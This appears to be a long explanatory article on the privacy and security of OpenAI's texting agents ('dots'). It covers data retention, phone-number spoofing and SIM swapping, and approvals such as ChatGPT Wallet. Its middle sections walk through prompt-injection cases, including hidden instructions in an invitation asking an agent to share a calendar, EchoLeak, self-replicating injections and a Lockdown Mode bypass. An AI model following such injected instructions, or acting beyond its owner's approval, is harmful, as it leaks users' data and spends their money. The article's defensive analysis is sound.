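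Under that policy, OpenAI may use people's content to train its models unless they opt out. Content includes prompts, images, audio and data from connected services, which seems to cover texts and voice notes to a dot. People can opt out through the model-improvement setting under Data controls in ChatGPT's settings, but this doesn't stop OpenAI from storing the texts or using them to run the dot.

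OpenAI's *Consumer privacy* describes efforts to remove personal identifiers wherever possible from the content OpenAI trains on. That helps with names and phone numbers, but probably less with a text like "my sister, the only vet in town, is closing the practice in May", which identifies someone without naming her.

OpenAI says it removes a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days. It may keep data longer for security, to deal with fraud or abuse, or because the law requires it. It may also keep content it has already separated from a user's account, if the user had allowed training. Deleting the conversation later may not remove that separated copy, so someone who wants to avoid this has to opt out of training before sending the text.

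OpenAI says in its instructions for ChatGPT that deleting the memory summary and turning memory off doesn't delete past chats. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again doesn't delete the original source either. These instructions predate dots, whose memory may work differently. If it works the same way, an owner who wants to erase a fact has to delete both the memory and the conversation it came from.

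Deleting the thread from the phone is the easiest step and probably achieves the least, because it leaves the copies at OpenAI and Linq in place. That may be enough for someone about to lend the phone to a child, but not for someone who regrets sending a photo of a passport.

Other people can see the content in some circumstances. OpenAI's policy allows it to monitor content to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and to give service providers, which would include Linq, the data they need for their work. OpenAI and Linq may disclose data in response to legal demands, so an investigator who can't get a readable iMessage from Apple could ask OpenAI or Linq for a text sent to a dot.

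### The penetration tests

OpenAI says that, as part of its partnership with Linq, it did extensive penetration testing with its most capable AI models and outside security firms. In penetration testing, people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

Linq is a sensible target for such tests because it handles messages for many customers and relies on software to keep each customer's data separate. For example, according to its API reference, a customer who submits the ID of another customer's photo gets an error that doesn't confirm the photo exists. A tester would try to get around that check.

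OpenAI's release note gives no results from the testing. It omits the firms' names, whether they attacked Linq's systems, OpenAI's or the connection between them, how many serious flaws they found, and whether anyone has fixed those flaws. It calls the testing "extensive" without giving its length. The statement is some evidence that OpenAI took the risk seriously, but rather weak evidence about how secure the service is.

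The tests also concern the risk of outsiders breaking in, which is different from the risk in the argument above. Even a perfect result wouldn't change what Linq and OpenAI can read as a normal part of running the service.

### The owner's other conversations

OpenAI promises that texting a dot doesn't give it access to the owner's other conversations. There is good reason to believe this, because a dot is another contact on the phone, and a contact normally can't read the owner's messages with other people. A dentist's office that texts an appointment reminder, for example, can't read the patient's family group chat. Setup doesn't involve installing an app that could read the phone's messages. OpenAI also keeps dots out of group chats, where they would see other people's texts.

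A contact can learn more about the owner than the messages and read receipts reveal. Linq's API lets its customers ask an iMessage contact to share their location and, if the contact agrees, check it repeatedly until the sharing stops. There is no indication that dots do this, but they may one day ask, since an owner's location would be useful for errands such as timing a grocery delivery.

OpenAI's promise applies only to texting, not to the rest of ChatGPT. Two months earlier, the company had released a feature designed to look through a person's other conversations.

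### The Apple Messages plugin

OpenAI launched its Apple Messages plugin on August 20, 2026, according to *Is AI reading your attorney client text message*, a note to clients from the law firm Holland & Hart. The plugin lets ChatGPT search and summarize conversations in the Messages app on a Mac, draft replies and send them. It works in the desktop app with ChatGPT Work and Codex, on Macs with Apple chips.

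*ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) lists three permissions a user must grant on the Mac. AppleScript lets one program give commands to another. Accessibility lets a program operate other apps much as a person would. Full Disk Access gives a program access to files that macOS normally blocks, including the message history. OpenAI told Sataua that the plugin uses these existing macOS features rather than a special connection built by Apple.

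| | Texting a dot | Apple Messages plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Messages within reach | The thread between owner and dot | The message history on the Mac |
| Sender of outgoing texts | The dot | The user |
| Special permissions | None known | AppleScript, Accessibility, Full Disk Access |
| Usual place of storage | Company servers | The user's Mac |

Sataua's report in Fortune gives the main objection to the plugin. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, calls it "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and compares it to spyware. Walsh accepts that the mathematics of Apple's encryption is intact. But once a message arrives and the Mac decrypts it, another company's software can read it too. The person who installs the plugin has agreed to this, but the people who wrote the messages haven't, and nobody notifies them.

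Walsh is also concerned about a "side door". If a copy of an encrypted conversation ends up on another company's servers, hackers, insiders or governments may be able to get it there. Proton, which sells privacy products that compete with OpenAI's, makes a similar argument and also warns about Full Disk Access.

OpenAI says the plugin doesn't upload or index a person's message history. ChatGPT reads messages only when the user's request calls for them, such as reading a thread to summarize it. The desktop app stores the resulting conversation on the Mac by default. If the user chooses cloud storage, the message content follows the same retention rules as the rest of the conversation and may inform ChatGPT's memory.

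OpenAI told TechCrunch that it does not save content from messages to its servers, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*. This responds well to the fear that OpenAI is collecting everyone's old texts, but less fully to the concern that messages are sent to OpenAI at all. ChatGPT's large models run in data centers, so the text of a thread almost certainly has to go there for the model to summarize it, even if OpenAI doesn't keep it afterwards.

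The reply also doesn't help the people who never agreed. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the security company Lookout, finds "spyware" a little too strong, since spyware works without the user's permission and this feature is off until the user turns it on. But Richardson still sees a significant risk to a channel that people have treated as secure. That seems about right. Anyone could always screenshot a text or paste it into ChatGPT, one message at a time, but the plugin makes years of other people's messages easy to search.

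Of Walsh's two concerns, consent is mostly not a problem with a dot, because the owner knows who is at the other end and nobody else is in the thread. The side door is a bigger problem than with the plugin, because texts to a dot routinely go through company servers. Texting a dot is therefore less private than using the plugin for the owner's own words, though the plugin is usually less private for a friend's.

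Information may also pass between the two features through ChatGPT's memory. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT Work to summarize a thread with their brother and stores that conversation in the cloud. ChatGPT's memory may then include the fact that the brother is looking for a new job. A new dot starts from that memory, so it may have this information without ever having had access to the thread. This wouldn't break OpenAI's promise about texting, but the brother might still be uncomfortable with it.

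### Forwarding a friend's message

A friend's words can reach a dot without a plugin. Suppose a friend texts a dot's owner that she is frightened about a hospital scan on Tuesday and would like company, and attaches a photo of the appointment letter. The owner forwards the text and photo to the dot and asks it to clear Tuesday afternoon and suggest a kind reply. The owner means well, and this is a good use of an assistant.

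If both friends use iMessage, end-to-end encryption protects the message until it reaches the owner's phone. Forwarding it to the dot creates a new message, and Linq receives the text and the photo. Under its standard settings, Linq keeps the photo until OpenAI deletes it. The dot needs only the date and time, but its model also reads the friend's full name, date of birth and hospital department. Linq and OpenAI then both have medical information about the friend, who may not use either company's services.

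The friend has little control over her messages once the owner forwards them to the dot. If she deletes the originals, the forwarded copies remain. The owner's setting determines whether OpenAI may train on the copies, and she has no setting of her own. Depending on where she lives, she may have a legal right to ask OpenAI to delete data about her, but she would first have to find out that it has any. OpenAI has still kept its promise, because the owner shared part of the friends' conversation and the dot never gained access to the conversation itself.

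Walsh describes a screenshot as one person breaking another's trust rather than letting a third party into the conversation. By that distinction, the owner is responsible here. That is fair, but the ease of forwarding also contributes. Forwarding the letter to a contact called something like "My dot" feels like making a note to oneself, even though showing it to a stranger at a messaging company would feel odd.

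Most forwarded messages are harmless, such as a friend's suggestion to meet at a Thai restaurant at seven. When a message is more sensitive, the owner can usually get the same help without forwarding the original. "Keep Tuesday afternoon free" is enough for the calendar, and "A friend is nervous about a medical appointment, what could I text her?" should get an equally kind reply. Asking in the ChatGPT app keeps the message from Linq, but not from OpenAI. Photos are harder to trim than text, but cropping the letter to the date and time would remove most of the unneeded details.

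Some messages are better kept away from the dot. In its advice about the Apple Messages plugin, Holland & Hart recommends that lawyers and clients avoid texting about highly sensitive matters. A client who forwards a lawyer's text to a dot for a plain-English explanation shares the lawyer's advice with two outside companies. The client would do better to call the lawyer.

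## Who can give a dot instructions

When OpenAI announced the texting beta, it told owners that "you're the only one who can text your dot" and that the dot can't text anyone else. For example, an owner's brother who has the dot's number can't text it to ask what he is getting for his birthday, and the dot can't text him to ask what he would like.

However, OpenAI can't see who is typing. Its software receives a message and the number it came from, and the rule presumably works by comparing that number with the one on record for the owner. A match is good evidence that the message came from the owner's number. It is weaker evidence that the owner is holding the phone, because people lend and lose phones, and almost no evidence that the owner wrote the words, because people forward text that others wrote.

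### A phone number as identification

A mobile number identifies a person only indirectly. The carrier links the number to a SIM, the card or, on newer phones, the built-in chip that identifies a phone to the network. The phone is usually with its owner. A company that relies on the number trusts the carrier to have linked it to the right SIM and the customer to have kept hold of the phone.

Faking someone else's number is hard on iMessage, because a phone has to register a number with Apple before it can send from it. It is easier with SMS, since some services let the sender choose which number appears. OpenAI therefore has good reason to ignore instructions that arrive by SMS, whether or not it lets the dot send its own texts that way.

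When OpenAI verifies accounts, it accepts mobile numbers but not landlines or internet numbers such as Google Voice's, which it associates with more fraud and abuse, according to its *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP*. It is unclear whether a dot has the same restriction.

The check could also reject the dot's owner. An iPhone can send iMessages from an email address instead of a phone number, so the dot might not recognize an owner who changes that setting.

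### A child with the parent's phone

Suppose a nine-year-old borrows a parent's unlocked phone and texts the dot, "Order the big castle set." The text comes from the parent's phone and number. The dot might detect that the request is unusual, but a parent in a hurry could easily have sent the same text.

OpenAI limits dots to adults, but that rule applies to the account holder and doesn't identify the person typing. Asking for approval may not help much either. If a child requests a purchase from a parent's phone and the dot texts back to confirm, the child can answer "yes" on the same phone. Approval protects the owner from someone else's request only if it reaches the owner by another route or requires something the other person doesn't have, such as the owner's face or fingerprint.

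Many instructions to a dot are requests for information, which are less likely than purchases to trigger an approval. A dot with access to order confirmations could immediately answer "What am I getting for my birthday?", and that answer is harder to undo than the purchase of an unwanted castle set, which can be returned to the store.

The child could probably open the ChatGPT app too, since apps usually stay signed in. OpenAI introduced locked chats on October 20, which hide selected ChatGPT conversations behind a four-digit PIN or the phone's own authentication, but they wouldn't hide a thread in Messages. The simplest precaution is to restrict the phone to one app before handing it over, which both iPhones and Android phones allow.

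A thief with an unlocked phone can give the dot instructions just as the child can, and will know better what to ask for. The owner can sign in to ChatGPT on another device and pause the dot, preferably before contacting the carrier.

### Numbers that move to another phone

In SIM fraud, often called SIM swapping, a criminal persuades or bribes someone at a carrier to move a victim's number to a SIM card the criminal controls. The victim's phone loses its signal, and the criminal receives the victim's calls and texts. Criminals usually do this to collect the login codes that banks and other companies send by text.

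The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, adopted rules against this in 2023 that require carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number and to notify them of the request. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's guidelines on digital identity, classifies login codes sent over the phone network as a restricted method. It advises services to check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before relying on these codes.

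A dot relies on the owner's phone number more heavily than a bank does. A bank normally uses a texted code as a second check after a password, but a text from the right number may be all someone needs to start giving a dot instructions. A criminal who takes over the number and registers it for iMessage or RCS could ask for the owner's travel dates or a summary of recent emails from the bank. The criminal's phone wouldn't have the earlier messages, but the dot would still remember them.

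OpenAI could catch some of these cases because Linq's notices of incoming iMessages show whether the sender's device is new to that line. If a known number appeared on a new device, OpenAI could require the owner to confirm the change in the ChatGPT app before the dot answered. Owners would face this extra step only when they bought a new phone. It is unclear whether OpenAI does this.

A number can also reach a stranger without any crime. Carriers reuse numbers, so if an owner gives one up and forgets that the dot still has it, the dot may text whoever gets it next. That person might receive a message such as "Your landlord wants to raise the rent by $140. Should I draft a reply?" As far as the dot's software can tell, the dot has followed the rule, because it has texted only the number on record. The stranger could reply that this is the wrong number, or could ask for the landlord's email.

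The same device check would help if the stranger wrote to the dot, but not if the dot wrote first. To cover the second case, OpenAI or Linq could check the FCC's database of reassigned numbers before a dot sends a proactive message to an owner who hasn't texted for months. The database shows whether a carrier has permanently disconnected a number since a given date.

OpenAI doesn't let people change the phone number associated with their account, according to its *How to change the phone number associated with your account*. They can't unlink the number either, according to OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT*. After someone permanently deletes a consumer account in good standing, OpenAI removes the number from its system 30 days later. These rules are for account numbers, and the texting beta may well have its own, more flexible setting.

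Old numbers have already caused trouble elsewhere in ChatGPT. In *Codex client auth forces WhatsApp code to a dead number*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, users complain that Codex locked them out by sending codes to numbers they no longer had. One had lost an Estonian business number and couldn't get in even with passkeys. A few forum posts are weak evidence of how common this is, but an owner about to give up a number should first disconnect the dot from it, or pause the dot if the profile has no option to disconnect.

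### Signing in with a passkey

The ChatGPT app can identify its owner in stronger ways, such as with a passkey, a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on the person's device or in their password manager. When the person signs in, the device usually checks their face, fingerprint or PIN, then uses the private key to answer a new challenge from the website. The passkey works only on the website it was made for, so a convincing fake site gets nothing useful.

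A second factor is an extra check after a password, such as a notification to approve on another device. A code sent by text has the same weakness as the phone number. The table compares texting with an app account that uses a passkey and has no fallback to text codes.

| What happens | Texting the dot | ChatGPT app with a passkey |
|---|---|---|
| Someone borrows the unlocked phone | They can give instructions | They usually can too, if the app is signed in |
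| A criminal moves the number to another SIM | The criminal may be able to give instructions | The number alone isn't enough |
| A carrier gives the number to a stranger | The stranger may receive the dot's texts | The number alone isn't enough |
| A web page contains hidden instructions | The dot may read them | The dot may read them |

The condition about text codes matters because OpenAI lets some people open an account with a phone number alone, and anyone who takes over that number may be able to get into the app as well. Adding an email address gives these users other ways to sign in, including through Google, Apple or Microsoft.

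Stronger checks can also keep out the owner. According to OpenAI's *Delayed sign-in verification in ChatGPT* (2026), some users had trouble signing in on December 5, 2026, because the notifications they needed to approve arrived late or not at all. An owner with this problem could probably still text the dot without that approval, which is convenient but less secure.

Since September, ChatGPT has also had a security history that lists the time, location and device of recent sign-ins. Texting a dot isn't a sign-in, so the history probably wouldn't show someone else using the owner's number. The owner would be more likely to find evidence of that in the dot's list of recent tasks.

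### "Your dot needs you to log in"

OpenAI's rule doesn't prevent a stranger from texting the owner and claiming to be the dot. Suppose an owner receives a link with the message, "Hi, it's your dot! I need you to log in again to finish your refund." The request would have been odd in October, but it is quite believable now that real dots can sign in to websites.

The safest response is to leave the link alone and check the dot's Activity view in the ChatGPT app. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) recommends opening that view once a week anyway. A real request should match a task listed there, and a scammer who knows only the owner's phone number can't add one.

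The message thread is a helpful but weaker clue. Owners can save the dot as a contact during setup and distrust any "dot" that writes from somewhere else. But SMS allows forged numbers, so a fake text may appear under the saved contact. Details about the owner's life are weak evidence too, because a criminal who had bought the store's stolen customer records would also know which television the refund is for.

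OpenAI keeps a list of its authentic email domains, apps and phone numbers. In July, before the texting beta, the only number on it was 1-800-ChatGPT. OpenAI could easily add one shared number for all dots. If each dot has its own number, displaying it in the dot's profile would make more sense.

The best clue in the text itself to whether it is a scam may be what it asks for. In a real sign-in with 1Password, the owner chooses a saved login, checks the website's address and approves. The owner can also type the password into a form that ChatGPT displays, which sends it to the dot's browser without showing it to the model. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI tells people never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation. A text that asks for any of these in a reply is either a scam or a serious mistake by a real dot, and the owner should refuse in both cases.

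### Why a closed line doesn't stop prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, a third party places instructions in material that an AI system reads, to make the system do something its user didn't ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, which tries to trick people. The attacker doesn't need the owner's number or any way to text the dot.

The attack is possible because OpenAI's instructions, the owner's text and the web page the dot has just opened all reach the language model as one long sequence. Markers can show where each part came from, and training can teach the model to obey some parts and only read others. But the model can get this learned distinction wrong, whereas an ordinary operating system can strictly block one program from changing another's files.

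To do the television errand, the dot has to read a receipt, a product page and a price-match policy, all written by people who can't text it. If one of the pages contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the customer's receipts to another address, the model has to recognize that it is part of the page and not a request from the owner. OpenAI lists many places where an agent may find such instructions, including email attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and social media posts.

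Researchers have found this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used AI assistant for office work. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability from mid-2025, a specially written email could make Copilot leak confidential data. Cross (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the user didn't have to click anything, because Copilot processed the email in the background. Dots also work in the background, so an owner may not be watching when a dot opens such an email.

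The attacks have become less obvious. According to OpenAI, early ones could be as simple as adding a direct command to a Wikipedia article, and models with no training against such attacks often followed the command. Newer attacks borrow from social engineering, the manipulation of people. OpenAI's example is a friendly email that follows up on last Thursday's meeting and lists action items. This is a problem for a dot because finding the action items in an email is the kind of help its owner wants.

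### A forwarded invitation

Suppose an owner photographs a paper invitation to a school fair and texts it to the dot with the message, "Put this in my calendar." The owner hasn't read the small print at the bottom, which contains a request for AI assistants to share the family's full calendar with the organizer "so we can plan volunteer shifts".

The owner is texting from their own number, but the request for the calendar comes from the organizer. The dot should add the fair to the calendar but keep the calendar private. Ideally, it would also tell the owner about the small print.

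The dot can't ignore every instruction in a forwarded message, because invitations often include ones that guests want help with, such as "reply by Friday" or "bring a dessert". It has to judge which instructions fit what the owner asked for. Adding the date clearly fits and sharing the calendar clearly doesn't, but registering the family through a link is less clear, so the dot should ask the owner first.

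Forwarding can make this judgment harder than it is on a web page, because software that labels material by its source could treat everything from the owner's number as the owner's words. A photo of an invitation keeps it separate from the owner's typed request. If the owner copies the invitation into a text instead, the organizer's words and the owner's run together unless the owner marks where the invitation begins. The owner could write "Add only the date and time below to my calendar" above the copied text, which marks where the invitation begins and limits what the dot is asked to do with it.

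The effects of a successful attack may also outlast the task. Cross reports that researchers have used prompt injection to plant false information in an agent's long-term memory, where it survived into later sessions. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025 with memory off, which the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists as a safety measure. Dots, however, depend on memory. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says that users can't currently view or delete individual dot memories, so an owner who suspected that an invitation had added something to the dot's memory would have no direct way to find it.

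### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and automated monitors look for attacks and block them as they happen. Link checks and sandboxing, which confines an agent's work to a restricted environment, limit what a misled model can do. OpenAI also has its own staff and outside experts attack its systems, and it pays researchers who report new attack methods. For dots, OpenAI adds a separate check before the dot acts.

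OpenAI's help pages, as Xcelcor quotes them, say the protections reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a guide for plugin developers, advises them to assume that prompt injection will get through to their software. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI thinks the problem may never be fully solved.

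OpenAI defends this view by pointing out that nobody has fully solved scams against people either. The Decoder, a technology news site, calls the comparison misleading because scams exploit human inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. The Decoder is right about the cause, but the newer attacks do resemble scams, and both problems call for similar precautions. A company that expects some injections to succeed should limit what its agent can do in response to one text or web page, just as a bank limits transfers because it expects some customers to fall for scams.

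One such limit is Lockdown Mode, which restricts or disables risky features such as web browsing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 and had extended it to more ChatGPT users by June, according to Mascellino's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (2026). In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed it and that OpenAI had patched the flaw. It is unclear whether Lockdown Mode works with dots. If it disabled a dot's browser, the dot couldn't do tasks such as checking the price of a television.

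OpenAI also advises users to give agents specific tasks and only the access they need. Its example of a risky instruction is "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The advice is sensible but conflicts with the main attraction of a dot, which OpenAI promotes for ongoing responsibilities. An owner who follows the advice strictly gets something closer to a scheduled task. A reasonable compromise is to let the dot watch for many things but strictly limit what it may do about them.

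### How often attacks succeed

OpenAI published test results for two of its current models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on October 7, 2026. Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile instruction. For indirect attacks, in which the instruction arrives in a document, email or web page, Cross gives scores of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. Indirect attacks are the relevant ones for a dot that only its owner texts.

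These scores are only a rough guide to how well a dot would resist attacks. The indirect scores come from CellCog, a blog that analyzed OpenAI's report, and Cross repeats them without describing the tasks, the number of attempts or whether the attackers could adapt after a failure. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, a different model from the one tested.

Even so, some arithmetic helps to show what a score like Sol's would mean. Suppose the model resists each attack with a probability of 97.13%, and that the attacks are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is then 1 − 0.9713ⁿ:

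| Attacks the model reads | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 100 | 95% |

Most owners may never face 24 attacks. But an attacker can send an email to a million inboxes, and at the same rate that email would mislead about 28,700 agents. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because an email that fools one copy of a model will often fool others, so attackers can keep testing emails until they find one that works and send that.

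This is why the programmer Simon Willison argues that "99% is a failing grade" in application security. He was responding in 2025 to OpenAI's chief information security officer, who had called prompt injection an unsolved problem. His argument is a strong one against relying on the model alone, but an attack that misleads the model may still have to get past a monitor, a link check or an approval before it harms the owner. The surrounding software can also make things worse in ways that a model's test score wouldn't reveal. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents, that let prompt injections run unauthorized code.

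Attacks may also spread between agents. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI testing system found injections that made agents copy the malicious text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm. It saw no effects outside the simulated tests and plans to train future models to resist such attacks. The finding will be more relevant to dots if OpenAI goes ahead with giving them their own email addresses, because strangers and their agents could then write to a dot directly, though they still couldn't text it.

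## What a dot may do without asking

A dot can make mistakes without anyone tricking it. It might misread a date, order from the wrong branch of a store, or answer an email its owner was deliberately ignoring. The owner's settings largely determine whether a mistake stays inside ChatGPT or reaches someone else.

OpenAI tells new owners that they choose what a dot can do on its own. They make this choice in several places, but OpenAI sets some limits that owners can't change.

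### Access, standing rules and approvals

An owner gives a dot access to an inbox, a calendar or another service by connecting it through a plugin. OpenAI says more than 4,000 apps are available this way. A standing rule sets what the dot may do whenever a certain situation comes up, such as declining any meeting that clashes with the school run. An approval is the owner's explicit consent to one action before the dot takes it, such as sending a particular reply to the landlord.

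Owners can easily give a dot more access than they intend. Someone who connects an inbox so that the dot can find a receipt is probably thinking only about reading email, but the same plugin may also let the dot send messages. Standing rules and approvals are supposed to keep the dot from using that ability in ways the owner never wanted.

According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, an "app permission" determines when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act in it. It doesn't connect the account, and it can't change what the other service allows. If an employer's calendar lets staff see meeting rooms but not book them, no ChatGPT setting will let a dot book one.

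A new dot has access to very little. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, a first look for the Apple-focused site MacStories, Voorhees (2026) describes a dot that began with only its own Linux computer, then asked for other tools as tasks required them. This seems a good design, because a request for calendar access makes more sense just after the owner has asked for help with a meeting than on a long setup screen.

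Owners can also give a dot access to a Mac, which is a much bigger step than connecting one app. The dot can then use the Mac's files and programs as well as its own computer, as long as the ChatGPT app is open on the Mac. Voorhees found that owners had to grant this access on each Mac itself, which is inconvenient if their other computers are in another building. But this presumably also prevents someone who has borrowed the owner's phone from adding the owner's Mac just by texting the dot.

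Owners can set standing preferences for how a dot acts through an OpenAI feature called Custom Rules. It is unclear whether a rule can switch off the approvals that OpenAI has built in. A broadly worded rule can also cover more than the owner intended. "You can answer emails about scheduling" could include an email from a former partner proposing a new arrangement for the children's weekends, which an assistant shouldn't handle. "You can accept weekday meetings from people at my company" leaves far less to interpret.

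### Which actions need consent

Ordinary ChatGPT plugins seem to have cautious default settings. Todoist, which makes a to-do list app, tells its customers that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before writing anything through the Todoist plugin, because the plugin can change their data. Users can adjust how often ChatGPT asks. Administrators of company workspaces have a similar control, and OpenAI describes an "Always ask" setting under which ChatGPT asks even before reading an app's information. Dots may well follow the same settings, but these instructions are about ChatGPT in general and don't confirm that.

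More is known about what dots do on websites and with money. The table combines OpenAI's statements about dots, several taken from Xcelcor's December 3 reporting, with Voorhees's experience of a new dot.

| Action | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|
| Using an app or tool for the first time | Give permission when the dot asks |
| Opening a new website | Depends on the cloud browser setting |
| Signing in to a website | Approve once, after which the dot stays signed in until the session expires |
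| Requesting a refund from a store | Approve the request, in OpenAI's television example |
| Paying or making a booking | Answer when the dot asks, as OpenAI has designed it to do |
| Buying with ChatGPT Wallet | Pass a security check for every purchase |
| Changing a password or transferring money | Take over and do it personally |

The cloud browser setting has three choices, including "Always ask" and "Always allow". With "Always ask", the dot asks before it opens each new site. OpenAI doesn't recommend "Always allow". Xcelcor advises readers to "keep" "Always ask", which suggests that it is the default, but Xcelcor compared the menus with OpenAI's help pages and didn't test them on an account.

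The strictest limit is on passwords and transfers. The dot can't carry out these actions even if the owner approves them, which protects owners who would approve without thinking. The dot has to ask before making bookings and payments, but this protects the owner less if the model has to recognize by itself that an action is a booking or payment. A free trial that becomes a $15 subscription after a week is not obviously a payment on the day the dot signs up, and a restaurant reservation may cost money only if the guests don't show up. OpenAI runs a separate check before a dot acts, which could catch cases the model misses.

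A single approval allows the most when it lets the dot sign in to a site. For example, the owner of the television approves a login to the store so that the dot can look up the refund. The dot finishes in two minutes but stays signed in, possibly for weeks, with access to the order history, the saved addresses and perhaps a stored credit card. The owner agreed to the login but was probably thinking only of the refund.

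Owners can sign the dot out of a site early by opening Cloud browser in ChatGPT's settings, selecting Cookies under Browser data, and clearing the data for that site. Few people will remember to do this after every errand, so it makes sense to reserve it for sites where a stranger could do real damage. Xcelcor advises starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later.

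### Approving by text

In the texting beta, an owner can't complete some of the actions above just by texting "yes". Wallet needs the owner's face or fingerprint, a 1Password login needs the owner's approval in 1Password, and the owner has to take over the browser to change a password. The dot can text the owner that one of these actions is waiting.

It is unclear whether owners can approve everything else by text, including the refund request. Allowing it would be convenient, since someone who starts a refund by text from a bus stop wouldn't have to open another app to approve the next step. But a child with a parent's phone could then approve requests too. OpenAI could reasonably let owners approve small, easily undone actions by text and require the app for anything larger, which is roughly how its rules for money already work.

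It is also unclear whether an instruction counts as an approval. An owner who texts "Tell Dana I'll be ten minutes late" has given the recipient and the message, and most people would be annoyed if the dot then asked whether to email Dana. With "Sort things out with Dana", the dot would have to decide what to offer and perhaps what to apologize for. A sensible dot would send the first email without asking and show the owner a draft of the second.

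Short replies can also be ambiguous. If a dot has asked about a refund and a dentist's appointment on the same morning, "ok" could answer either question or both. The dot can avoid this by asking about one thing at a time and including the details in the question: "The store will refund $300 to the card you paid with. Should I send the request?" The owner can answer that from the phone's lock screen without remembering an earlier conversation.

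### Paying with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, two weeks after the texting beta. It is the clearest example of how a dot gets its owner's approval, because OpenAI specifies both what the owner sees and how they agree.

The owner first asks the dot to add a card. It must be a Visa, Mastercard or American Express card issued in the United States, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). The owner also needs a US billing address. Wallet saves the card, so the owner enters its details only once.

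Say the owner then asks the dot for a gray wool sweater under $80. The dot searches, compares and takes its choice to the store's checkout. Before it pays, the owner reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the selected card. The owner then authorizes the purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID or Touch ID, according to OpenAI's *Note de lansare* (2026), the Romanian edition of its release notes.

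Wallet pays with a payment token, which stands in for the card's number, expiration date and security code. The store can charge the token much as it would charge a card, but neither the store nor the dot receives the real details. A thief who later steals the store's customer records won't get the card number from this purchase, and neither will a web page that tricks the dot into revealing what it knows. The charge still goes to the owner's card, which keeps its usual rewards and its protections in disputes that qualify.

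OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls Wallet the first to combine hidden card details with a security check for every purchase. Wallet requires the check whether or not the dot asks first, so a dot that has misunderstood its owner or been misled by a prompt injection can fill a cart but can't pay through Wallet without the owner.

It also largely solves the problem of the castle set. The child can text the request from the parent's phone, and the dot may find a good price, but the purchase then needs the parent's face or fingerprint. A child who knows the phone's passcode might still be able to approve it, since many apps accept the passcode when a face scan fails, though it is unclear whether Wallet does.

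A fingerprint is good evidence of who approved a purchase, but not of how carefully they read it. Some details may not be on the screen, since OpenAI's list of what the owner reviews doesn't include the delivery address, the return policy or whether a hotel booking is refundable. A dot could also choose the right hotel and total but the wrong weekend, so it is safer for owners to check dates and addresses themselves, particularly if they have moved recently.

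Wallet's face check also covers only purchases made through Wallet. Many people store a card in their account at a large online store. A dot signed in to that account could presumably order through the store's own checkout, where the protection is OpenAI's weaker promise that dots will ask before paying. An owner who wants the face check every time can delete the card from the store and let the dot use Wallet.

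An order can fail even after the owner approves it. OpenAI warns that some websites may not support purchases by agents, and tells owners to look for the merchant's confirmation after checkout. Steele reports that many businesses have begun to block agents. The week Wallet launched, United Airlines announced a policy restricting agents' access to its website and app, both directly and through travel agencies. OpenAI published guidance for businesses the same day as Wallet, partly to keep them from blocking its agents by accident, but it can't do much about companies that block them on purpose.

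Wallet was at first available only to Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI extended it to Plus subscribers there on December 2, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

OpenAI told Steele that it expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, by approving them in advance within limits on the amount, category or period. This would be an improvement for things a household buys every month, such as dishwasher tablets, because nobody needs to review the same order each time. A $40 monthly limit would also cap the cost of a mistake, which approving a purchase carelessly with a fingerprint doesn't. But the limit wouldn't make the dot choose well, and an owner who approved a broad category such as "clothes" could end up returning many purchases.

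### How often a dot should ask

The first argument for frequent approvals is that the owner knows things the dot doesn't. A dot may find an open slot with the owner's usual dentist, unaware that the owner left after an argument over a bill. Being better at scheduling wouldn't reveal this, but the owner would spot the problem immediately. If the dot has to ask first, the owner can stop the action before it has any consequences. Asking also gives the owner a chance to notice that the dot has followed an instruction from a web page.

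Even a very reliable dot will make enough mistakes that it matters what it may do without asking. Suppose a dot takes 20 actions a day and gets 99.5% of them right, which a person would call excellent. Over a 30-day month, it would take 600 actions and make an average of three errors that its user would have to clean up. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month without any is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. The error rate is invented for illustration, and nobody has published a measured one for dots.

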